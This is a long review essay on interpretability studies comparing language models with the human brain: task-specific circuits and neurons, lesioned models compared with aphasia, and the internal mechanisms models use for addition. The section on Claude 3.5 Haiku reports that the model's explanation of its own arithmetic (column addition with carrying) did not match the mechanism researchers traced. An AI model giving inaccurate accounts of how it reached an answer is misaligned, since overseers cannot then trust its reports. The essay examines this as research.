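Hanna and colleagues instead started from what the model needs to perform a task. To test Mahowald and colleagues' conjecture that models might develop separate machinery for formal and functional competence, they chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional ones, such as remembering which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital. They left out social reasoning because models of the size they could study were poor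 at it.

They then looked for the circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked connections between attention heads and layers of neurons with a refined form of attribution patching, and kept adding connections from the top of the list until the circuit could do the task nearly as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they gave everything outside it the activity from the other half of a minimal pair. If the full model scores *m*, the model with only its circuit intact scores *m*₁, and the model running entirely on the altered input scores *m*₀, then the circuit's faithfulness is

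*F* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀).

Hanna and colleagues required circuits to have an *F* of at least 0.85, where 1 means that a circuit performs as well as the full model. The circuits were small, with 0.71% of the connections on average for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for answering questions about the colours of objects.

Hanna and colleagues first measured how much the circuits overlapped by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 1,000 connections that share 200 would score 200/1,800, or 0.11. The median for all pairs of tasks was also 0.11. Pairs of formal tasks had a median of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one. The difference is small, and the formal tasks do not appear to rely on a single system for language. The researchers note that in people, the same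 language network responds to both grammar and word meaning.

In Llama 3, the researchers also looked for a circuit for sums written in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =". It overlapped with the formal circuits about as little as the functional circuits did, so the overlap did not come only from reading the question. Every circuit used the layers of neurons, but leaving out everything common to all the circuits only reduced the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

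They got a different result with their second measure, each circuit's faithfulness when run on the other tasks. The median was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks. For circuits run on tasks from the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks clustered together. This grouping was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

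The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Two circuits might share only a tenth of their connections, but those could be the ones that most affect performance. Hanna and colleagues consider faithfulness important for this reason. Even so, a median faithfulness of 0.11 means a formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The models seem to have several language mechanisms with some important parts in common.

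### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

This study put comparing numbers, recalling facts and keeping track of objects in one functional group, although people use different brain systems for different kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore asked whether kinds of reasoning separate from one another as well as from language. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

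They gave every neuron a score with attribution patching:

attribution = (activity on the original input − activity on the alternative input) × gradient.

Here is how the formula would treat three invented neurons on the pair 86 + 15 and 86 + 16:

| Invented neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the 86 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Responds to the last digit but hardly affects the answer | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
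| Responds to the last digit and affects the answer | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the third neuron scores highly, because it both responds differently to the two sums and influences the answer. The first may be just as necessary, since adding 15 to 86 requires using the 86. Both sums also involve carrying a one, so a neuron that responds to the carry would score zero on this pair. Han and colleagues add up the scores over the whole task, usually about 1,000 pairs, so such neurons may still get high totals from other pairs. But a neuron that does the same thing in both halves of every pair will never score highly, even if the model depends on it.

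The two sums have the same grammar, so any neurons that process the grammar drop out of the results for arithmetic. Han and colleagues also calculated scores only at the last position before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the question. Both choices make reasoning and language tasks less likely to appear to share neurons.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and measured overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues. The average overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for pairs from different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 when they come from the same domain and about 120 when they don't. Two random sets of that size would share only a handful, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

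They also used a clustering program to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap alone. The groups closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The neurons for the four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appeared in early ones.

### What the models lose

Han and colleagues then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. When both tasks came from the same domain, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points. When they came from different domains, it fell by 2.5 points. These are the averages for each domain:

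| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own tasks after ablating own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks after ablating own neurons | Loss on own tasks after ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
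| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Language separates most clearly from the other domains. Ablating the neurons for language has little effect on the other domains, and vice versa. This double dissociation holds on average across many items and many ablations in six models, so it does not depend on a few extreme cases. It is therefore much stronger evidence than a contrast between two patients with opposite impairments, and a single shared resource is very unlikely to explain it.

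The ablation evidence for a separate system is weakest for social reasoning, where it is only suggestive. The difference between 7.9 points and 2.0 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074), and neither was that between 7.9 and 3.7 (*p* = 0.146). The overlap results do separate social reasoning from the other domains, so the ablation test may just need more tasks.

Formal reasoning also contributes heavily to the average loss within a domain, because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks that share a domain. If each domain counted equally, that average would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks combine two or three numbers, written in symbols or words, by addition and subtraction or by multiplication and division, so we should expect them to share neurons.

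The kind of ablation makes a larger difference. Swapping in activity from the other half of the pair, as Han and colleagues did in their main experiment, pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A stroke does not supply a patient with misleading information, so setting neurons to zero is perhaps a closer comparison, despite its own problems. In Qwen2.5-32B, the model in which they tried both, this gave much smaller losses:

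| Domain | Loss on own tasks, activity replaced from the other input | Loss on own tasks, activity set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The separation survived, since ablating a domain's neurons in this way lowered performance in the other domains by no more than 0.7 points on average. This check is especially useful for language. A neuron that processes only grammar will have nearly the same activity for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so swapping one value for the other could hardly affect the sum. Setting the neuron to zero removes its contribution altogether, and the model could still reason afterwards. But the small losses also suggest that a task needs far more than the top 0.1% of neurons.

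In a further test, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This looks more like a dissociation in a person than the models' babble in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with non-words, which can pick out anything involved in processing ordinary text, while Han and colleagues used contrasts like "key" and "keys", which pick out something much narrower. The rubber band test is also only one question, which Han and colleagues offer as an illustration.

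### How much separation depends on where the list ends

Hanna and colleagues found little difference in overlap between formal and functional tasks, whereas Han and colleagues found a fourfold difference between pairs within a domain and pairs across domains. The models and tasks were different, but much of the disagreement may come from how many parts each group counted. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with longer and shorter lists of neurons:

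| Share of neurons on each task's list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The last row is close to the medians of 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues reported. The match may be partly coincidence, because Hanna and colleagues counted connections, not neurons. But they also kept adding parts until each circuit could do its task, while Han and colleagues kept only the parts with the strongest effects and did not test whether these were enough to do the task. The two studies are compatible if the neurons that matter most are specialised and rely on many others that are not.

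Ablation shows the same trend. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, tasks in the same domain lost 43.0 points and tasks in other domains lost 16.6. Some of the decline in the overlap ratio is inevitable, since longer lists from the same pool of neurons share more. But the decline in the ablation ratio suggests that the less important neurons really are less specialised. It is reasonable to call the result "modular" if that means some neurons matter much more for one domain than for others, but the word would mislead if it suggested that the model has four self-contained parts.

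### Whether the groups reflect reasoning or vocabulary

Tasks about emotions mention people, and tasks about buoyancy mention objects and water. The groups might therefore reflect what the questions are about instead of how the model answers them. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both halves of a minimal pair right 77% of the time on language, but only 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on reasoning because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both inputs. Overlap was about 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks, and the remaining difference was only marginally significant.

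The questions alone therefore do not produce the four groups. But GPT-2 may be too weak for this result to be conclusive. If the difference between two inputs hardly affects a model, the method has little to measure, whatever the model represents about their subject matter. A better comparison would be a model that responds clearly to the difference but still cannot solve the problems.

The second test compared the neuron results with several measures of similarity between the questions. The clustering program recovered the four domains far less well from these measures than from neurons, where it scored 0.78. It scored 0.39 with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole sentence), 0.36 with embeddings of single words, 0.12 with word counts and 0.04 with Qwen's own representations of its input tokens.

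Han and colleagues also estimated how much belonging to the same domain raised the overlap between two tasks, after controlling for the similarity of their questions. The estimate was 0.47 standard deviations when they measured similarity with word embeddings, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings. Both were significant. Sentence embeddings better capture the meaning of a whole question and account for more of the grouping, and a large model may represent meaning in even more detail. Similarity in meaning therefore probably explains part of the result, but not all of it.

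Neither test fully controls for similarity between the tasks' answers. Han and colleagues measured only the similarity of the questions, but they scored neurons at the point where the model is about to answer. The arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that help the model produce a number would be important for both, even if the model worked out those numbers by quite different steps. Similarly, neurons that promote emotional words could link the three emotion tasks. Similar answers cannot explain every connection within a domain, because some code tasks have answers such as "banana" or "lose". A control for answer similarity would show how much of the connection it explains.

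### Does the division mirror the brain?

Han and colleagues conclude that the organisation they found "mirrors that of the human brain". The evidence supports a limited version of this claim. Tasks that they expected to use the same brain network tend to share more of their most important neurons in models. But the overlap is a modest 12.9%, which means that two tasks from the same domain have about 23% of their top neurons in common. It isn't clear how this compares with people, because functional MRI averages over a great many cells, so two tasks that activate the same region might use mostly the same cells or mostly different ones.

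Shared neurons also do not establish a shared procedure, since the same neurons could take part in different computations. In three of the four logic tasks, the two halves of a pair give the same premises, but one asks which conclusion is right and the other asks which is wrong. If the model makes the same deduction in both cases, the neurons responsible for it would receive low scores. The method might instead pick out neurons that respond to "right" or "wrong" and choose the answer accordingly.

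Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, and compare it to echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and whales. One explanation for specialised areas in the brain is that they save energy, since fewer cells need to be active at once. Nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons, so saving energy cannot be the only reason for specialisation. Han and colleagues think separate neurons may stop different kinds of processing from interfering with each other, and may let the model learn about one domain without overwriting another. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. The comparison with echolocation is also imperfect, because language models did not develop independently of humans. They learn from text that people wrote, so some of the division could come from the way people write about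 different subjects.

The mapping from tasks to brain networks is less certain than the word "mirrors" implies. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested many of their tasks against brain responses, and that their assignments are hypotheses based on what each network is thought to do. Their assignment of all four logic tasks to the multiple demand network, along with arithmetic and code, already looks doubtful. All four logic tasks require deduction, and two are syllogisms. But the McGovern Institute at MIT, describing the study by Kean and colleagues, reports that this network was active when people worked out a rule from examples and did not seem to be involved when they judged whether a syllogism was valid. Fedorenko is an author of both studies. Kean's publication list (2026) also includes a preprint called *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*.

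If people do use a different network for deduction than for arithmetic, then models that group the two together differ from people, though Han and colleagues count this overlap as agreement. They suggest using models to predict which brain networks a new task will engage, then checking the predictions with functional MRI. Scanning people while they do the 46 existing tasks would be a good first step.

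## Whether damaged language models fail like people with aphasia

If a model and a brain handle language through the same mechanism, damage should make them fail in similar ways. The ablation studies above mostly measured how far accuracy fell, but two systems can lose the same number of points while making different mistakes. Clinicians have spent more than a century sorting the mistakes people with aphasia make into types, so researchers can compare a damaged model's mistakes with them. Four studies from 2026 damaged language models and compared the output with the speech of people who have had strokes.

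### Two types of aphasia and how clinicians score them

Clinicians classify aphasia by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what others say, as *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Two of the four studies concentrate on Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, shown here with invented samples of someone retelling Cinderella:

- People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop grammatical words and endings. They understand others fairly well. "Girl... mop, mop floor. Sister mean. Ball... shoe. Prince... find."
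- People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, sometimes at length, but convey little. They use wrong words and sounds, and they understand others poorly. "Well, she went over with the thing they had before, and he put the pumple on it, so they were all going round for the other one."

Two other types, conduction and anomic aphasia, are harder to recognise from a story. The main difference between them is that people with conduction aphasia have trouble repeating what they hear, and telling a story does not test repetition.

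The Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, scores spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. It combines these into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The quotient measures how severe the aphasia is, while the type depends on which abilities a person has lost, so two people with the same quotient can have different types.

### Choosing components from patients' speech

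In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) claim that damaging chosen components produces deficits like those of both types of aphasia. They compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 small networks, called experts, and only 8 of them process any given token.

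To choose which components to damage, they trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient and added up the sizes of these products for each component. The total estimates how much the component contributed to fitting the patients' speech. They then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of components by setting their output to zero or replacing their weights with random numbers. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

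Wang and colleagues scored the models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the cut-off for aphasia. Scores fell steadily as the damage increased, and fell further than they did after the same amount of random damage. Damage to the Broca and Wernicke components eventually caused similar losses in OLMo, but in OLMoE the score fell faster when the Wernicke components were damaged.

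The comparison with random damage is good evidence that the chosen components matter for language. But it cannot show that the models developed two types of aphasia, because the quotient measures only severity. Evidence of two types would have to show, for example, that damage to the Broca components spares comprehension, but the published results combine comprehension with the other subtests.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences. It assigned 80% to 95% of the models' output to the intended type, but this output came from the copies that had learned to imitate patients' speech through training, not from the damaged models. The evidence that damage itself produces different types is a handful of sample replies. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE gave a minimal affirmation after damage to its Broca components and repetitive or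 irrelevant replies after damage to its Wernicke components.

The way they chose the components is also a problem. Losing a component that helps a model imitate halting speech would not necessarily cause halting speech. An actor playing someone with aphasia, for example, relies on a healthy language network to do it.

### The same symptoms in different combinations

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, examined such claims by damaging models without trying to produce any particular type of aphasia. They scored the output with the Text Aphasia Battery, a test they had helped develop for systems that only read and write. The test covers writing short passages of connected text, word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each response for 21 symptoms, such as missing grammatical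 words or unclear meaning. When Roll and colleagues compared models with people, they left out two symptoms involving pauses, because pauses are hard to recover from text.

They damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. In each layer, they set between a quarter and all of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices at a time, four in the attention heads and three in the neurons. This produced 112,426 outputs. They scored these outputs and 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, in the same way. Of the texts, 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

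Every symptom in the test appeared somewhere in the models' output, but how often each appeared was very different:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently, which matters more than their separate rates because a clinical type of aphasia is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. In a smaller collection that speech-language pathologists had scored by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three pairs did in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a rule for recognising one of the classical types, but none of the 255 model texts did.

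Damage to the layers of neurons produced vague, formulaic and off-topic text more often than damage to attention did, but the symptom rates differed by only a few percentage points. When Roll and colleagues looked for matches with human types of aphasia, they found that some ablations resembled some types more than others. They consider the differences from human aphasia much larger than these resemblances, and conclude that its symptoms depend on how the human brain is organised and would not appear in every system whose language is disrupted.

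Some of the differences have simpler explanations. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token, which encourages loops. The human texts are transcripts of speech, while language models learn mostly from writing. A person who cannot find a word may stop, say "um" and try again, but a model produces a token at every step, even if it is a poor one.

Anatomy may also explain why symptoms occur together in patients. One artery supplies several neighbouring brain areas, so a single stroke can damage areas with different functions. A model could process language much as people do and still not show the same combinations of symptoms when damaged, because it has no equivalent of the artery. The results of Roll and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against calling a damaged model's output aphasia, but weaker evidence that the undamaged model works differently from a brain.

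### Searching for heads that produce a chosen type

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a direct search for damage that produces each type of aphasia. The researchers asked 11 models, with 0.8 to 13 billion parameters, to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. AphasiaBank has transcripts of people doing the same two tasks.

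The researchers trained a classifier on these transcripts to recognise speech without aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and conduction or anomic aphasia. They added a fifth class, "model scrambles", for failures that no patient produces, such as stray brackets or the same fragment repeated over and over. When they tried an earlier method, which chose damage by how closely the output resembled patients' speech, the classifier labelled 35 of 47 outputs as scrambles.

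Their search has three steps:

1. Switch off each attention head alone, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier then gives to the target type.
2. Switch off heads together, starting from the top of the list, until that probability passes 0.5.
3. Switch heads back on for as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The search produced Broca-like output in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and task and Wernicke-like output in 17, and all the failures were scrambles. When asked to tell the story of Cinderella with 101 attention heads turned off, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The damaged model still answered yes when asked separately whether it knew the story.

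Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, but some of its labels are doubtful. Pythia-6.9B, with 13 attention heads turned off, answered the sandwich request with "You have to ask for it!", and the classifier labelled this complete, grammatical sentence Broca-like. The classifier also recognised only 42 of 92 Wernicke's aphasia transcripts that were not in its training data.

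The sets of heads found for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily. In the 13 cases where the search found both types for the same model and task, the median overlap was 54% of the smaller set. Altogether the sets shared 517 heads, three times as many as expected by chance, and the overlap was significant in 11 cases. When removing a head made the output more Broca-like, it usually made the output more Wernicke-like too. In people, by contrast, clinicians traditionally link Broca's aphasia to damage in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's to damage in the temporal lobe.

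Part of this overlap may come from how the search breaks ties. In Llama-2-13B-chat, about 1,300 of the 1,600 heads made no difference to the Cinderella story when switched off individually, so they tied in the ranking. The search adds tied heads in layer order, whichever type it is looking for. Two long lists could therefore share many heads just because both extend into the tied heads.

The damage rarely produced the same type of aphasia on another task. When the researchers gave the damaged models the other narrative task and five prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, the classifier found the intended type in 1 of 184 answers. The models were still generally impaired. Across all the successful searches, their median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions was 4, compared with 8.5 before the damage. But the resemblance to a particular type of aphasia was limited to the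 answer that the search had used.

The short questions can also be used to check comprehension, which is better in Broca's aphasia than in Wernicke's. The ablated models showed the opposite pattern, with a median score of 2 out of 15 for the Broca ablations and 4 for the Wernicke ablations. Six of the 15 Broca ablations left the model unable to answer any question correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because five of the questions test repetition, and because a patient who cannot speak may still be able to nod or point, while a model can only show that it understood by writing.

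The researchers could also produce both types without damaging the model. They recorded a model's average activity as it read transcripts from people with one type of aphasia, subtracted its average activity on transcripts from people without aphasia, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 after ablation in the same models. A model can therefore produce aphasic speech with all its parts working, perhaps as it can adopt a dialect, so it is risky to infer from a symptom that a particular part has failed.

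### Predicting a stroke from a model's errors

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, asked whether a damaged model's errors correspond to damage in particular places in the brain. They began with stroke patients, using 214 who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted an equation of this form:

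predicted damage = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (share of semantic errors) + *b*₂ × (share of phonemic errors) + ...

Calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one. The equation has a term for each kind of response, and the *b* values differ between regions. In the region where damage was most predictable, the equation accounted for 26% of the variation in damage among patients whose data had not been used to fit it.

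They then added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model that can process images, one layer at a time, and gave it the same tests. They classified its errors as they had the patients'. For each way of damaging the model, they put the proportion of each type of error into the equations to predict a stroke, then compared this predicted stroke with the average damage in the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The match was better than with randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of cases for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion, when about 50% would be expected by chance. The median increase in correlation was small, about 0.08 on each task.

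These percentages are weaker evidence about the model than they seem, because the equations use only the proportions of errors. A random-number generator that made 30% semantic errors and 10% phonemic ones would get the same predicted stroke and the same five closest patients as a model with those proportions. One would expect a result above chance if errors predict damage among the patients and the model's proportions are not too unusual. Running the test on made-up proportions would show how much the model adds.

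The anatomical pattern has the same weakness. When the model made mostly semantic errors, the equations predicted more damage to the brain's ventral stream, a set of regions associated with meaning. When it made more phonemic errors, they predicted more damage to the dorsal stream, which helps assemble speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues caution that this division may come from the patients used to fit the equations, whose errors already followed it. That is very likely given the form of the equations, because if semantic errors go with ventral damage in those patients, the equations will predict ventral damage for any source of semantic errors.

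Fridriksson and colleagues say their results leave open whether the model and the brain share an internal organisation. They propose working in the opposite direction, from patients' errors to the damage that reproduces them in the model. If semantic errors matched damage to some layers and phonemic errors matched damage to others, the evidence for a shared organisation would be stronger, because the model would have to contain a division between the two.

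The studies so far disagree about what different layers do. Fridriksson and colleagues found that early layers could take more damage than middle ones, whereas Roll and colleagues found that damage to early layers did the most harm. The two groups used different models and different kinds of damage, which may explain the disagreement, but mapping layers to brain regions would require more consistent results.

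The most informative result may be that phonemic errors were much rarer in the model than in the patients. People assemble a word from its sounds, so damage can make them produce a distorted word such as "sheeb". The model works with tokens, which are often whole words, so it is more likely to produce the wrong word than a distorted version of the right one. Here the pattern of errors does show that the model and people produce words through different steps.

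### What producing a symptom can prove

Researchers who study strokes start with damage that nobody chose for its symptoms. They find out where it is and what the patient can no longer do, and they look for connections that hold across many patients. The search for Broca and Wernicke heads instead starts with the symptom and tries sets of heads until one produces it. A model with 1,600 heads has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible sets, so it is not very surprising that one of them leads to a short text that a classifier labels Broca-like.

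A successful search of this kind shows only that damage can produce the symptom. Evidence of shared organisation would have to come from effects the search did not select for. The same damage should produce the same type of speech on a new topic, since someone with Broca's aphasia does not become fluent when the topic changes from Cinderella to sandwiches. It should also produce the other features of that type, such as fairly good comprehension, but the ablations did neither.

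They were also fragile. When the researchers restored the normal output of a single head while the model read the prompt, the answer usually stopped resembling the target type, but 80% of the answers were then scrambles and only 13% resembled ordinary speech. This looks more like the effect of a chance combination of heads than of damage to a system responsible for grammar or meaning.

Even damage that passed these tests would not establish separate modules, because Plaut and Shallice's reading network produced opposite deficits without them. It would still be much better evidence than a search for symptoms. Researchers can get it by choosing which parts to damage for some other reason and only then looking at the errors. Han and colleagues came close to this when they identified language neurons from grammatical minimal pairs and switched them off. The model then answered one question with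 correct physics but poor grammar, and nobody had tuned the damage to produce that answer.

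## How models add two numbers

Addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have not only damaged a model but tried to trace its steps. It is also convenient for comparing models with humans, because schools teach people how to add.

### How people add

People have several ways to add 36 and 59. A child might start at 59 and count up 36 more. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes this as a procedure that subtracts one from the first number and adds one to the second until the first reaches zero. Counting works for any pair of whole numbers, but it is slow. For small sums such as 6 + 9, most adults remember the answer.

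In column addition, as Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI-rithmetic*, a person lines up the two numbers, adds each column from right to left, and carries a one to the next column whenever a total exceeds 9. To add 36 and 59, a person adds 6 + 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Someone who has memorized the one-digit sums and knows this rule can add numbers of any length.

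In column addition, carries move from right to left, so each digit of the sum can depend on the columns to its right. A language model writes its answer from left to right. If it answers immediately, it has to write the leading digits without first writing out the carries they depend on.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to find features, which are directions in the model's activity that each tend to represent one recognisable property. To learn what each feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the answer.

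The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 helps to activate one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

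The paths then combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that people memorise. In column addition, people also carry a one from 6 + 9 to the tens column, but neither path in the model does this. The model doesn't need to carry because its estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten.

The method works only if the estimate is within 5 of the right answer. With an estimate of 89, the model would answer 85 instead of 95, because 85 is closer. Estimating this closely is easy with two-digit numbers, but if two six-digit numbers add up to about a million, the estimate must be accurate to 5 parts in a million. The method is therefore unlikely to work on long numbers unless the model splits them up.

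The model uses the feature for 6 and 9 in many settings. The feature was also active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year of publication. The citation contained no explicit sum, but adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995, because of how the journal numbers its volumes. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 made the model predict 1998 instead, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature was active again in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. The model has evidently learned a reusable step, rather than just memorising the answer to 36 + 59.

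### How the model explained its answer

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before, both those that estimate the sum and those that compute the last digit.

Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people described their own methods. It learned to add through whatever adjustments to its connections produced correct answers, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match.

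Feynman and Tukey also described how they counted, and their descriptions fitted the tasks that disrupted their counting, but the model's description failed the equivalent check. A single exchange cannot show how often such mismatches occur, but it does mean a model's account of its own method is poor evidence that it uses that method.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more mathematical account. It tests three models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three models, each number in these sums is a single token.

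Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe a model's activity for a number *a* with the formula

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), ...], for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The nine quantities in the brackets are *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four values of *T*. *C* is a table of weights that converts them into the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine together give a position on a circle, and *T* is how much *a* must increase to return to the same position. A point that moves around a circle while climbing steadily traces a helix, and here all four circles share the same climb.

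To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as the clock network of Zhong and colleagues does. This is how it would work for 36 + 59:

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
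| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

The steady climb distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle, the climb and the circle that repeats every 100 would be enough to identify a number, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10, neighbours are 36° apart and easy to distinguish, although 85 and 95 share the same position. The large circle gives the approximate size and the small ones refine it, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

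A model could instead place numbers along a line and add their distances. Kantamneni and Tegmark found an almost perfectly straight line of numbers in GPT-J. But when they added numbers along it, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, because even slight irregularities in the line spoil the result. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave GPT-J a sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the activity that the helix formula gives for a different number. At the most responsive layer, this raised the score for the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used GPT-J's real activity for the new number. A nine-term polynomial, which has as many terms as the helix but no circles, raised the score by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from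 GPT-J's activity hurt its performance about as much as removing all of its activity for the number. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds.

The evidence for rotation is weaker. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only suppose that the neurons multiply coordinates as the clock network does, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama's activity less well than GPT-J's, and they think Llama probably uses other procedures too.

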